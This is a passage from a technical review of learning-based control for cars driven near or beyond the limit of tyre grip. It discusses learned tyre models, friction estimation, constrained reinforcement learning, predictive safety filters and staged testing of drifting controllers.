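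But a policy that has to work on many surfaces may not use all the grip available on any one of them. If it can't tell whether μ is 0.8 or 1.0, it has to take every bend at the speed that is safe for 0.8, which is 11 per cent slower than it could go at 1.0. This may be one reason why, as Hildisch and colleagues note, RL controllers on real cars had consistently lapped more slowly than the best conventional ones.

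### How little sliding a tyre model needs

Djeumou and colleagues set out to learn the tyre forces of a modified Toyota Supra from its own sensors. A car on the road can't measure these forces directly, but they can be calculated from its motion. When a rear-wheel-drive car isn't braking, its front wheels produce only a sideways force, which leaves three unknown forces, one at the front and two at the rear. The single-track model has three equations, so measuring how speed, sideslip and yaw rate change is enough to solve for all three.

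To these points they fitted a curve whose general shape they had chosen in advance:

F(z) = a₁ + a₂ e^(−a₃|z|) tanh(a₄(z − a₅)),

where z is the slip. The tanh term makes the force rise and level off, and the exponential makes it decline after the peak. A very small neural network sets the five constants according to the car's speed and motion, so the curve can shift as the suspension moves. Because the formula already has the shape of a tyre curve, the network doesn't need many examples to learn it.

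The team first used about an hour of earlier driving on one set of tyres. They then fitted a different make of tyre at the rear, and a safety driver drove for about three minutes on an open test area, both with the tyres gripping and while drifting. Training on this new data took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. The table gives the car's typical (root-mean-square) distance from its path when it drifted a figure of eight under computer control.

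| Rear tyres | Hand-tuned tyre formula | Learned tyre model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.77 m | 0.40 m |
| New | 2.02 m | 0.27 m |

The second row overstates the learned model's advantage, because the team did not retune the conventional formula for the new tyres. The safety driver ended that run early because the car was straying too far. The comparison on the original tyres is fairer, and there the learned model still reduced the error by more than three-quarters. The three minutes of data also included slides, which meant taking the car beyond the limit. In this case, a skilled human did the driving.

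In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to model the front tyres' sideways force in a full-size car built for drifting. The controller in *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) updates its model during the drive and needed no separate training session for new tyres. It drifted a nearly unmodified Lexus LC 500, in which controllers with physics-based models had failed to complete the tests.

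SPLIT, from 2026, keeps the physics-based model and learns only its errors. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the error in a new situation from errors recorded in similar ones, and makes no correction where it has no data. The estimate depends on three quantities (front slip angle, rear slip angle and motor torque), while earlier error models used five. With ten values of each, three quantities give 1,000 combinations and five give 100,000, so a car can cover a much larger share of them in the same driving time.

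In simulation, a car using SPLIT started with no data and drove ten laps of a 2.3 km circuit, storing 4,151 measurements. Its lap time fell 9.8 per cent, from 109.35 s to 98.6 s. An older method, which had to re-examine all its data at every update, never beat 104.75 s. In an earlier paper, *Learning Based MPC for Autonomous Driving Using a Low Dimensional Residual Model* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated car's lap time fell from 119.63 s to 104.85 s with fewer than 200 updates to the stored data. About four-fifths of that improvement came in the first two laps after learning began.

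SPLIT also drove an electric test vehicle around a 579 m concrete track, and was faster on almost every section with the learned corrections than without them. Braking reduced the available cornering force more noticeably on the real vehicle than in simulation. This limited the uncorrected model's performance when the car braked in a bend, but the corrected model learned the effect. Both SPLIT and its 2024 predecessor limit slip angles to keep the tyres out of saturation, so their results cover driving up to the limit but not sliding.

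More accurate predictions don't always produce better driving. Jank and colleagues compared ways of calculating the steering angle for a simulated racing car. The best neural network had 39.7 per cent less prediction error than the team's hand-tuned formula, but its lap took 58.2 s, compared with 57.9 s for the formula. A simple polynomial was fastest, at 57.7 s. Both neural networks steered less than the simpler formulas while braking into corners, so the car turned later. Developers have to judge a learned model by how the car drives with it.

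### Letting the controller choose what to try

When a car learns from three minutes of unstructured driving, a human decides what it will learn. With active information gathering, the controller instead chooses manoeuvres that will reduce its uncertainty. Davydov, Djeumou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *First, Learn What You Don't Know*, using a Toyota Supra that was about to drift.

Their model adds a learned correction, θᵀφ, to a physics-based prediction. The features φ are 16 numbers that a neural network calculates from the car's motion and commands, and θ contains their weights. The team trained the network on about 19 minutes of drifting, including failed attempts. After that, the car only had to adjust the weights, using linear regression. The regression also gives a matrix, Λ⁻¹, that measures how uncertain the weights still are.

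To plan an informative manoeuvre, the controller minimises

ordinary driving cost − α × ½ Σ log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

while keeping the car on the track and its commands within the range of the actuators. The sum runs over the moments of the plan and the parts of the car's motion that the model predicts. It is large when the plan strongly excites features whose weights are uncertain, and α sets how much that information is worth compared with smooth driving.

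An example with a single weight shows why a car learns so little from gentle driving. Suppose the uncertainty Λ⁻¹ is 3. One measurement with φ = 1 reduces it to 0.75, but one with φ = 0.1 reduces it only to 2.91. The car would need 100 measurements with φ = 0.1 to learn as much as it does from one with φ = 1.

In the experiment, each learning run lasted 4.5 seconds and was planned around a straight acceleration from 27 to 72 km/h. The car drove roughly straight without the information term, but accelerated harder and swerved to both sides with it. The second run with the term was more violent than the first. The researchers then switched learning off and used each model for three attempts at drifting a figure of eight.

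| Driving used for learning | Remaining uncertainty about rotation | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| One straight run | 1.43 | Lost the drift after the first change of direction |
| One informative run | 0.81 | Spun after the second change of direction |
| Two informative runs | 0.49 | Completed the course every time |

Before any of these runs, the uncertainty was 3.05. Nine seconds of swerving were enough to prepare the car for a difficult drift, although the swerves weren't drifts themselves. The comparison is incomplete because the successful model had twice as much new data as the straight-run model, and the team did not try two straight runs. With equal data, the informative run took the car further round the course than the straight run did but didn't prevent a spin.

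Davydov and colleagues also tested whether the car could skip the preparation and learn while drifting. On a second course, where the controller had to start the slide by itself, the unprepared car needed more than 150 m to begin drifting properly, a delay the prepared car did not have. The comparison uses the better of only two attempts by each version. Even so, a controller that needs 150 m to learn how its tyres behave would not help a car that meets an obstacle 30 m ahead.

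The car planned each swerve using the uncertain model that the swerve was meant to improve, so the prediction that it would stay on the track could have been wrong. Berrueta and colleagues are planning similar experiments with a racing car that can exceed 80 m/s, where such a mistake would be far more serious. They warn that a controller rewarded only for information may drive erratically. Their design limits the tyre forces and the rate at which the car gathers information, and allows higher forces as the estimates improve. So far they have tested only the estimation, using 30 minutes of data that the car recorded at the Laguna Seca racetrack without choosing manoeuvres to improve the estimates.

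### What a short brake pulse can reveal

A car cannot safely swerve from side to side in traffic. If it needs to estimate only the current μ, it could brake briefly on a straight road and compare the wheel slip with the deceleration.

The Fiala model gives a rough estimate of how hard the car has to brake. The first column of the table shows the deceleration that a given wheel slip produces on a dry road with μ = 0.9, and the second shows the deceleration that the same slip would produce at μ = 0.3 if the tyre were equally stiff on both roads.

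| Deceleration at μ = 0.9 | Deceleration at μ = 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 g | 0.09 g | 8% |
| 0.25 g | 0.20 g | 20% |
| 0.50 g | 0.29 g | 41% |

When grip falls by two-thirds, the result of a gentle 0.1 g braking pulse thus changes by only 8 per cent. A slightly warmer or more worn tyre could have the same effect. A 0.5 g pulse makes the difference easy to detect, but uses almost all the tyres' grip on the slippery road. If it lasts a fifth of a second, it also slows a car on dry asphalt by about 3.5 km/h, which a following driver might not expect.

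A mild pulse is more useful for testing whether the road has some minimum grip. If the car decelerates at 0.25 g without its wheels starting to lock, μ must be at least 0.25, however stiff the tyres are, which rules out ice. The pulse doesn't show whether the car could swerve at 0.8 g, or whether there is a patch of ice further along the road.

Racing drivers find the limit in a similar way. According to *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024), an interview study with professional drivers, they make stronger and stronger inputs and compare the car's response with its usual stable behaviour. If the car neither understeers nor oversteers, they have not reached the limit, so they brake later or corner faster. They can do this because they take the same corners every lap. An ordinary car may drive a given stretch of road once a day, and the grip may have changed by the next time.

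### Learning on the car from the first lap

Hildisch and colleagues trained their policy without simulation, on a physical 1:10-scale racing car, and used only the car's onboard processor. Previous experiments of this kind were slower, and one needed three hours of training to drive round an oval at about 2 m/s.

A conventional controller followed a reference line, so the policy did not have to learn to drive from nothing. It could adjust the controller's steering by up to 8.6 degrees and its target speed by between −0.5 and +2 m/s. The policy received a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for leaving it. Training lasted as long as one battery, 20 to 33 minutes.

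On a 41 m track, the best lap time fell by 11 per cent, from 10.41 s with the conventional controller alone to 9.26 s with the trained policy. With more slippery tyres, the improvement was 5.4 per cent. The car reached more than 6.5 m/s, equivalent to about 74 km/h for a full-size car by the scaling used earlier. A version without the conventional controller eventually beat that controller too, with a best lap of 9.65 s, but it needed 82 minutes of training.

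A limit on the car's heading reduced the danger while the policy was still poor. If the car pointed too far from the direction of the reference line, the program switched the policy off and the conventional controller steered the car back. Each completed lap widened the permitted angle by a fixed amount, and each departure from the track narrowed it by the same amount. The policy had to stay close to the reference line at first and gained freedom as it improved.

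Because the two steps were equal, the limit could keep widening as long as clean laps outnumbered departures. That is acceptable for a model car, but a full-size one would need a limit that tightened much faster than it widened. Even after training, the policy left the track up to five times before completing 20 clean laps, mostly by clipping corners, while the conventional controller completed its 20 laps without leaving the track.

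Some of what the policy had learned also applied only to its training track. Hildisch and colleagues trained three versions from different random starting points, then tested them on a new layout without further training. One beat the conventional controller, but the other two kept leaving the track and the researchers had to stop them. Practising for one more battery charge made all three much more reliable. Learning on a real car removes the gap between simulation and reality for the conditions in which the car practised, but a road car would meet new bends and surfaces on every journey.

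### What can be learned below the limit

How close a car has to come to the limit depends on what its engineers want to know.

| What the engineers need to know | How they can find out |
|---|---|
| Mass, dimensions and yaw inertia | Workshop measurements |
| Delay of the steering and motors | Gentle driving, then a check under heavy load |
| Stiffness of the tyres | Ordinary driving |
| Whether μ reaches a certain value | Braking or cornering at that value |
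| The actual value of μ | Driving close to the peak of the tyre curve |
| Forces beyond the peak, and the change from grip to sliding | Sliding |

The delays need a second check because an actuator that responds well in gentle driving may not in a slide. The steering motor in Meijer and colleagues' BMW apparently had this problem.

A car can gain the knowledge in the last row without sliding itself. In Davydov and colleagues' experiment, the model had already learned how tyres behave beyond the peak from 19 minutes of earlier drifting, and the swerves then adjusted it to the car's present condition. A manufacturer could collect the sliding data with a few test cars and skilled drivers, and install the resulting model in every car of the same type. The Stanford dissertation *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling* proposes learning from the data of whole fleets.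 It notes that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collected almost two human lifetimes' worth of data in 2020 alone. Most of that is presumably ordinary driving, which can reveal much about tyre stiffness but very little about sliding.

It is less certain how well such a shared model would transfer. Davydov and colleagues tested one car, and the earlier results with new tyres also came from single cars. Nobody in these studies trained a model on one group of cars and tested it on another with different wear, loads and weather. Until someone does, a manufacturer can't know how much sliding each type of car needs, or how often to repeat it.

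## What keeps a learning car from crashing while it explores?

A controller that learns by sliding a real car will sometimes give wrong commands, so researchers need a way to let it experiment without crashing the car.

### Why a crash penalty is not enough

Deducting points for crashing can't prevent the first crash, because RL makes an action less likely only after the action has earned fewer points than expected. In the simulated recovery training described earlier, the policy lost 50 points for leaving the lane. A policy that had never left the lane would have learned nothing from that penalty, even if it were 5,000 points. Learning from the penalty usually takes many crashes, because one crash doesn't show which of the preceding commands caused it, but on a real car the first crash may end the experiment.

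A learning car can be penalised before it crashes. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the penalty can be a flag for an unsafe state or a number that varies with the distance to the boundary. With a varying number, the car loses points as it nears the edge of the road, so it can learn from near misses. But a slide can turn from a near miss into a crash in under a second, and the designers have to know in advance where the boundary is.

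Constrained RL takes crashes out of the reward and counts them separately, as a cost. At each step t the car collects a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, and the policy should

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ D,

where E is the average over all the runs the policy might make and D is the permitted cost. If crashes only reduced the reward, a large enough gain in speed could make up for them. A separate limit rules out that exchange.

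The limit still applies only to an average, which *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) writes explicitly as an expectation over episodes. Suppose a crash counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the limit D is 0.01. The policy may then crash, on average, in one run out of 100, or ten times in 1,000 practice runs.

The usual definition, as in *CSPO* (2026), also gives later crashes less weight, which loosens the limit further. If the weight falls by 1 per cent every hundredth of a second, a crash after two seconds counts as only 0.13 of an immediate one. A policy whose crashes all happened after two seconds could crash in about 7 per cent of its runs and still meet the limit of 0.01.

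A limit of zero would allow no crashes, but the learner can only estimate its average cost from runs it has already made. The limit also applies to the policy that training should produce, and earlier versions may break it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore looks at the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Two methods can produce equally safe policies but have very different cost rates.

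Many algorithms penalise unsafe behaviour and increase the penalty while that behaviour exceeds a set limit. *CSPO* notes that these corrections can overshoot and oscillate where the level of unsafe behaviour is very sensitive to small changes in the policy, and it scales each correction by that sensitivity. This should bring the policy back within the limit sooner, but the correction begins only after the policy has exceeded it. Protecting every run requires a system that checks each action before the car carries it out.

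### The safe set at the entrance to a bend

The check relies on the safe set, which contains the states from which some available control can still keep the car within its constraints. A car can leave this set well before anything visibly goes wrong.

Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a bend of 50 m radius. With μ = 0.8, it can take the bend at 71 km/h at most, and slowing to that speed under full braking takes 32 m. At 40 m from the bend, the car is still in the safe set. At 25 m it has left the safe set because no controller can now keep it on the bend, even though it is still in its lane, pointing straight ahead and not sliding.

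In general, a car at speed v has to start braking at a distance of

v²/(2μg) − R/2

before a bend of radius R. With μ = 0.5, the top speed in the bend falls to 56 km/h and the distance grows to 67 m.

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if it would take the car out of the safe set. If the filter assumes μ = 0.8 on a road where μ is 0.5, it lets the car continue for more than a second after full braking should have begun. The table shows the effect of differences between assumed and actual μ for a filter that waits until the last moment it calculates to be safe, then brakes as hard as the assumed μ allows.

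| Assumed μ | Actual μ | Braking starts before the bend | Speed at the bend | Tightest path at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 32 m | 71 km/h | 50 m radius |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 m | 56 km/h | 50 m radius |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 32 m | 87 km/h | 119 m radius |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 58 m | 65 km/h | 67 m radius |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 67 m | 56 km/h | 31 m radius |

A mathematical proof that the filter keeps the car on the road is therefore only as reliable as its friction estimate, and overestimating grip by even 10% makes the car run wide.

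### Checking each action

A control barrier function turns the safe set into a rule for individual actions. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, set out the standard form. The function h(x) is positive when the car's state x is inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter accepts an action if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

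where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that action and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. If the proposed action breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it.

For the bend, h can be the distance the car has to spare before it must brake fully. The rule then requires the car to use at least a share

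1 − γh/v

of its full braking. With γ = 1 per second, a car at 30 m/s may continue unhindered while it has more than 30 m to spare. With 15 m to spare it must use half its braking, and with none to spare it must use all of it. On the road with μ = 0.8, the filter thus begins to brake gently at 62 m instead of braking fully at 32 m. A larger γ makes it brake later and harder.

Even the gentle version fails if it assumes μ = 0.8 on the road with μ = 0.5, where full braking has to start at 67 m. At the edge computed from μ = 0.8, the rule requires 0.8 g of deceleration, but the tyres can supply only 0.5 g.

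The barrier function for the bend is simple because it depends only on speed and distance. For a sliding car, the function must also cover sideslip, rotation, steering and position on the road, and finding a valid one takes considerable expertise. Dallas and colleagues add that standard barrier functions use only the car's present state, so they can intervene abruptly and too late.

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set instead of relying on an engineer to find a formula for it. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to the edge of the track, which is negative once the car is off it. In the version that Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, use, the value of a state is

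V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))},

where f(x, u) is the state one step after taking action u. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it drives as safely as possible from now on. The states where V is zero or positive form the largest possible safe set.

The difficulty is the amount of computing that grid methods need. With 50 grid points for each quantity that describes the car, six quantities give about 16 billion states and eight give 39 trillion. The practical limit is six quantities, according to Oh and colleagues, but the vehicle model that Dallas and colleagues use has eight.

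A predictive safety filter avoids mapping the whole set in advance. At each step, it searches for a backup plan that starts from the car's present state. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), which describes a miniature car and its software, gives the calculation as

minimise ‖u₀ − u_d‖²

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X, uᵢ ∈ U and x_N ∈ X_N,

plus a term that discourages jerky commands. Here u_d is the action that the learner proposes and u₀ is the first action of the backup plan. Every planned state must respect the track limits X, every action must be within the car's abilities U, and the plan must end in X_N, a set of states that engineers already know to be safe. If a valid plan can begin with the proposed action, the car carries it out. Otherwise, it carries out the nearest action that leaves a way back.

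The final set, X_N, ensures that a valid plan always exists, provided that the model is right. After the car carries out the first action, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the controller can extend it because the car can stay in X_N indefinitely. Without a final set, the filter checks only the stretch of road that its plan covers. At 30 m/s, a one-second plan covers at most 30 m, so the filter would not react to the bend until it was 30 m away, which is too late even with μ = 0.8.

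In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) calculated such a final set for a nonlinear vehicle model and used backup trajectories to extend it while the car was driving. The extension matters in racing because a filter limited to the precomputed set would intervene in fast but recoverable manoeuvres. They tested the filter on a miniature remote-controlled car, both with a human driver and with a neural network trained by imitation.

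### Learning where the safe set ends

Neural networks can approximate V when a car's state has too many variables for a grid. The network has to be accurate at the edge of the safe set, but randomly chosen training states seldom lie there.

Dallas and colleagues generate the missing examples from trajectories that barely stay on the track. When such a trajectory touches the edge, the car must be moving parallel to it, since otherwise it would cross. They find many of these touching points, then use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, to calculate backwards in time to the states from which a car could only just have stayed on the track. In their tests, these states made up 60 per cent of the training examples, and the rest were states inside the track. For the comparison networks, they sampled boundary examples uniformly at random.

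| Network and training | Failure rate, uniform sampling | Failure rate, boundary trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 rounds | 66% | 30% |
| Three layers, 30,000 rounds | 50% | 45% |
| Three layers, 70,000 rounds, looking 4.5 s ahead | 35% | 16% |
| Three layers, 70,000 rounds, looking 6.0 s ahead | 47% | 36% |

In the plotted comparison, the uniformly trained network overestimated the safe set. This is the dangerous kind of error, because the filter then accepts actions from which the car cannot recover. The advantage of the boundary trajectories shrank with longer training, and the failure rate fell to 8 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the guarantee that comes with an exact V does not apply to a network that still fails.

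They also tested a filter that combined the learned V with the barrier rule, using a drive-by-wire vehicle with a motor at each wheel. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per decision. A human tried to race the vehicle round an oval defined on a large skidpad, with 20 m straights, bends of 12 m radius and edges 3 m either side of the centreline. The filter let the driver accelerate on the straights, then cut the drive torque by over 1,200 Nm before the bends, slowing the vehicle from 49 to 35 km/h. Following the centreline round a bend at 35 km/h needs a sideways force of about 0.8 times the vehicle's weight. The filter also changed the angle of the front wheels by up to 34 degrees, and the vehicle stayed within the edges.

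In one bend, a simulation indicated that the driver's own commands would have taken the car off the track. This comparison slightly favours the filter, because a driver who saw the car running wide might have steered more. The team reports no runs on a surface with less grip than it assumed in its model. The test does show that a learned filter can control a real car near the limit when the mistakes come from a human driver.

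Oh and colleagues also built their filter for human drivers, whose commands are as hard to predict as those of a learning policy. They trained it in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator, without access to the simulator's equations. One neural network learned Q(x, u), the value of taking action u in state x, and another learned a fallback that drives as safely as it can. Thirty times a second, the filter chooses an action close to the driver's that satisfies

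Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 V(x),

so a single step can use up at most 30 per cent of the remaining margin.

The filter evaluates 2,000 candidate commands on a line between the driver's command and the fallback's. When the researchers let it search the full range of commands, errors in the learned Q made safety unsatisfactory. Moving towards an action that the fallback network also favoured compensated for those errors.

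Eighty-three people drove a simulated Silverstone circuit for ten minutes to test this filter. Of these, 29 used it, 29 used a last-resort filter that did nothing until the car reached the edge of the safe set and then took over completely, and 25 had no help. The new filter intervened more often, during 30.3 per cent of the driving time against 19.7 per cent for the last-resort filter. But its average change to the driver's commands was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305, where each command runs from −1 to 1.

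Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without help. They also felt more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, so the main benefit of intervening early was smoother driving.

Collisions with the other car did not fall significantly. Oh and colleagues had trained the filter to treat opponents as part of the surroundings instead of as adversaries, because a filter that prepared for every swerve an opponent could make would never allow overtaking. They also kept the weather and track conditions fixed and switched off tyre wear, so the study doesn't show how well the filter would work if grip changed.

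### A filter around a policy that is learning to drift

In the experiments with human drivers, the filters had finished learning before anyone relied on them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) simulated a drifting car and placed a predictive filter around a policy that was still learning.

Ten times a second, the policy proposes a path curvature for the car to follow and a value for μ. The filter looks ten steps ahead and adjusts the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path and within about 11 degrees of the path's direction. A drift controller then calculates the steering and drive force. Training ran for up to 3,000 episodes of 18 seconds. Each episode started at 60 km/h and ended early if the car strayed more than 5 m from its path.

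The filter helped the policy learn. A policy that trained and drove with the filter had a 26 per cent smaller average distance from the path and a 42 per cent smaller heading error than one that did both without it. It also reached comparable performance in fewer episodes, although the extra calculation lengthened training from 16 hours 43 minutes to 19 hours 15 minutes. Errors in speed, sideslip and yaw rate hardly changed, so the filter improved how well the car followed the path but not how well it held the drift.

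But the filter did not keep the car safe early in training. It corrected the policy heavily, and the car still strayed so far that episodes ended prematurely. Five metres is more than the width of a lane, so on an ordinary road some of those episodes would probably have ended in a crash.

Such failures are unsurprising given the filter's design. It predicts the car's motion by holding speed, sideslip and yaw rate constant, and it leaves out tyre forces. It also doesn't require a plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, so a plan can satisfy every constraint for ten steps and leave the car unrecoverable on the next. The filter checks only the curvature, so the policy's value for μ goes to the drift controller unchecked, and a wrong value can make the planned drift impossible.

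Zhou and colleagues suggest that a car could do without the filter after enough training, to save computing time, but they don't report testing the policy they trained with the filter after removing it. Removing it could be risky because the training procedure stores the curvature that the policy proposed, not the corrected one that the car followed. If the policy proposes something dangerous and the filter fixes it, training credits the dangerous proposal with the good result. The corrections became smaller during training, but that alone doesn't show that the policy could manage without them.

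### Widening the limits after each successful lap

A filter with a fixed boundary needs a good estimate of that boundary before learning starts. Zhao and colleagues, who studied how drifting emerges in a simulated racing car, started with narrow limits instead. Their controller, a boundary-exploration learning MPC, let the car slide further only after it had completed laps successfully.

The car weighed 3.2 kg and drove on an 80 m track that was 1.5 m wide. It began with two slow laps at 1.2 m/s. From the third lap onwards, the procedure was as follows:

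1. The controller takes the states that the car passed through on its two most recent accepted laps, along with the number of steps it then needed to finish.
2. During the lap, it plans 1.25 s ahead. The plan must stay within the current limits on sideslip and yaw rate, and should end close to a blend of those earlier states. States nearer the finish score better, which gives the car its only incentive to go faster.
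3. After the lap, a program checks whether it was recoverable. The car may have crossed the track edge by at most 2 cm, the optimiser may have failed in at most 15 per cent of steps, and the calculated tyre forces may have exceeded the friction limit by at most 8 per cent.
4. A recoverable lap widens the limits by a fifth of their full range. Any other lap narrows them by a tenth, and the controller does not learn from it.

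The sideslip limit grew from 7 to 38 degrees and the yaw-rate limit from 138 to 344 degrees per second. These are the results at μ = 0.6:

| Lap | Sideslip limit | Lap time | Sustained drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7° | 49.95 s | None |
| 8 | 38° | 28.80 s | None |
| 10 | 38° | 26.80 s | None |
| 11 | 38° | 26.15 s | 0.70 s |
| 12 | 38° | 25.50 s | 1.00 s |

The car first drifted three laps after the limits had reached their full width. Limits wide enough to allow a slide were therefore not sufficient, and the car drifted only once it had learned to enter a corner fast enough to use most of the rear tyres' grip.

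The first drift came on lap 11, but that depends on how a drift is defined. Zhao and colleagues required at least 8 degrees of sideslip, a yaw rate of 26 degrees per second and 82 per cent of the rear axle's grip, all for 0.3 s. With a grip threshold of 75 per cent, the first drift would have come on lap 9, and with a threshold of 90 per cent there would have been none.

At μ = 0.8 and above, where no drift appeared, the final lap times were between 25.10 and 25.25 s, slightly faster than the drifting car's.

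Both controllers improved mostly by learning where on the track to speed up and slow down, and the wider limits contributed much less. The controller that kept the original limits throughout reached 26.75 s by lap 12, only 1.25 s slower than the one with wider limits.

The experiment is weak evidence of safety. The controller used the same model as the simulated car, and friction stayed constant during each run. No lap failed in the reported runs, so the rule for narrowing the limits never took effect.

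That rule would be too lenient for a real car. A good lap widens the limits twice as much as a bad lap narrows them, so the limits tend to grow as long as more than a third of laps succeed. Even Hildisch and colleagues' heading limit, which widened and narrowed by equal steps, was stricter. The program in the racing simulation also judges a lap only after the car finishes it, so it can make the next lap less extreme but cannot prevent a crash on the current one.

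The states from earlier laps form an empirical safe set, because the car has been in them before and completed the lap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety. A blend of two safe states may be unsafe. For example, if one lap passed a post on the left and another passed it on the right, the average of the two goes through the post. Past success is also weak evidence that the next lap will be safe if the track has since become wet.

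### How a tight filter limits learning

A filter that is too cautious can prevent the car from discovering how much grip the road has. Suppose the filter assumes μ = 0.5 on the road where μ is 0.8. The car brakes at 0.5 g, takes the bend at 56 km/h and never needs more than 0.5 g from its tyres. All its measurements are consistent with μ = 0.5, so repeating the bend never gives it the evidence it needs to brake later.

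Oh and colleagues faced a similar shortage of experience when they trained their filter. After each failure, the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, where almost nothing could go wrong. So before the practice began, they had one policy drive the car up to speed and then pushed it into danger with random commands, the actions that the network rated worst, or full throttle towards a corner. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks. The filter learned from a great many crashes, which was acceptable only because they were simulated.

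The human drivers may show the same effect. All of them drove a final session without a filter. The average lap time kept falling for drivers who had never had one, while those who had practised with either filter became slower than they had been with it. The differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the idea that people learn less from their mistakes when those mistakes are always corrected.

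In the drifting simulation, by contrast, the filter gave the policy more useful experience, because episodes lasted longer before the car strayed too far. A filter hinders learning little when it blocks only states from which the car could not have recovered, but more when it also blocks fast, unfamiliar states that are recoverable. In the lap-time experiment, the filter added less than 5 per cent to the lap time, but a policy that has never exceeded 7 degrees of sideslip may be useless for a car that must recover from black ice.

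Developers can reduce the conflict by learning where the boundary lies in simulation and using real driving only to correct it. The filter should loosen its limits in small steps and tighten them in large ones. If the road has μ = 0.5 and the filter raises its assumption from 0.5 to 0.55, the car reaches the bend about 9 km/h too fast. If the filter goes straight to 0.8, the car arrives about 30 km/h too fast. Small steps don't prevent the mistake, but they make a run-off area more likely to contain it.

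## How are extreme manoeuvres tested without endangering people?

Developers usually try an extreme manoeuvre in a simulator before they try it in a car. They then run the software on the car's own computer, and some teams also put it in a scale model. Finally, a full-size car performs the manoeuvre on a closed course. Each step makes the test more realistic, but mistakes also do more damage.

### From the simulator to the track

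Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real computer, and sometimes its real steering or brakes, to a simulated car that responds in real time. The tyre forces still come from a model, but the test can expose a computer that misses its deadlines or a steering motor that is too weak. Testing with a scale car adds real sliding at very little risk. A 3.2 kg scale car moving at 5 m/s has 40 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at the equivalent speed of 57 km/h has about 190,000 joules.

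The last column of the table gives sensible conditions for moving on, not legal requirements.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | What to show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare failures among thousands of skids and surfaces | Errors in its own tyre model | Few failures, even with the wrong friction, tyres or delays |
| Hardware in the loop | Late commands, weak actuators, poor responses to faults | Real tyre forces | Commands arrive on time, and the car stops safely after a fault |
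| Scale car | Whether the controller copes with real sliding and sensor noise | Full-size suspension, load transfer and tyre heating | Reliable recovery from skids that were not in the training |
| Closed course | How the full-size car behaves | How often emergencies arise in traffic, and most of their variety | Measurements match predictions at every speed tested |

A good score in simulation is, by itself, a weak reason to move to the next stage of testing. In the drifting experiment by Zhou, Lu and colleagues, the policy that scored best in simulation failed on the physical car. Engineers can learn more by recording the sideslip and rotation that the simulator predicts for a run, comparing them with the real car's measurements, and increasing speed only once the two agree.

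*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes constant interaction between simulation, closed-course driving and public-road driving. For instance, a failure on the track can become a new simulated test. Waymo reviews whether its system is ready before both closed-course and public-road driving. In a new area, the company starts with manual driving, moves to automated driving supervised by a trained operator, and then removes the operator.

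Waymo also specifies duplicate braking and steering actuators, and tests them with and without faults. Faults are especially dangerous at the limits of handling. At 100 km/h on dry asphalt, a car travels only about 19 m while swerving 2 m to the side. If the main steering motor fails during the swerve and the backup takes 0.2 s to respond, the car travels 5.6 m in the meantime.

### Precautions on a closed course

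The simplest precaution is empty space. A car that loses control while circling at the limit and slides straight on over the same surface needs about half the circle's radius to stop, by the earlier formulas for cornering speed and stopping distance. That is 10 m for a circle of 20 m radius, however slippery the surface. But someone or something has to notice the problem first, and a one-second delay adds 13 m on dry asphalt (μ = 0.9) and 4 m on a surface as slippery as ice (μ = 0.1).

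Test tracks make surfaces slippery by wetting smooth materials. Wet basalt tiles can be about as slippery as packed snow, and some wet ceramic tiles come close to ice. At μ = 0.1, a car reaches its grip limit on the 20 m circle at 16 km/h instead of 48 km/h, with a ninth of the kinetic energy. If it slides off the tiles onto dry asphalt, full braking can stop it in little more than a metre. The sudden grip can also jerk the car sideways, so the surrounding area has to be flat and free of kerbs.

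A wet surface can't replace a dry one in every test, because load transfer is much smaller and the tyres heat up less. A controller that passes on wet tiles may still fail in a violent swerve on dry asphalt.

To test recovery, engineers need a skid that the car's controller didn't initiate. A kick plate, the moving section of road that Lee and Kong simulated, can cause one. The operator can set the strength of the kick and vary its direction so that the controller can't predict it. A real plate would also test how quickly the car's sensors detect the skid.

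A steering robot, a motor attached to the steering wheel, can repeat a sequence of steering angles much more precisely than a person can. This lets engineers compare two controllers from nearly the same starting state. With robots on the pedals too, the car can perform the run with nobody inside.

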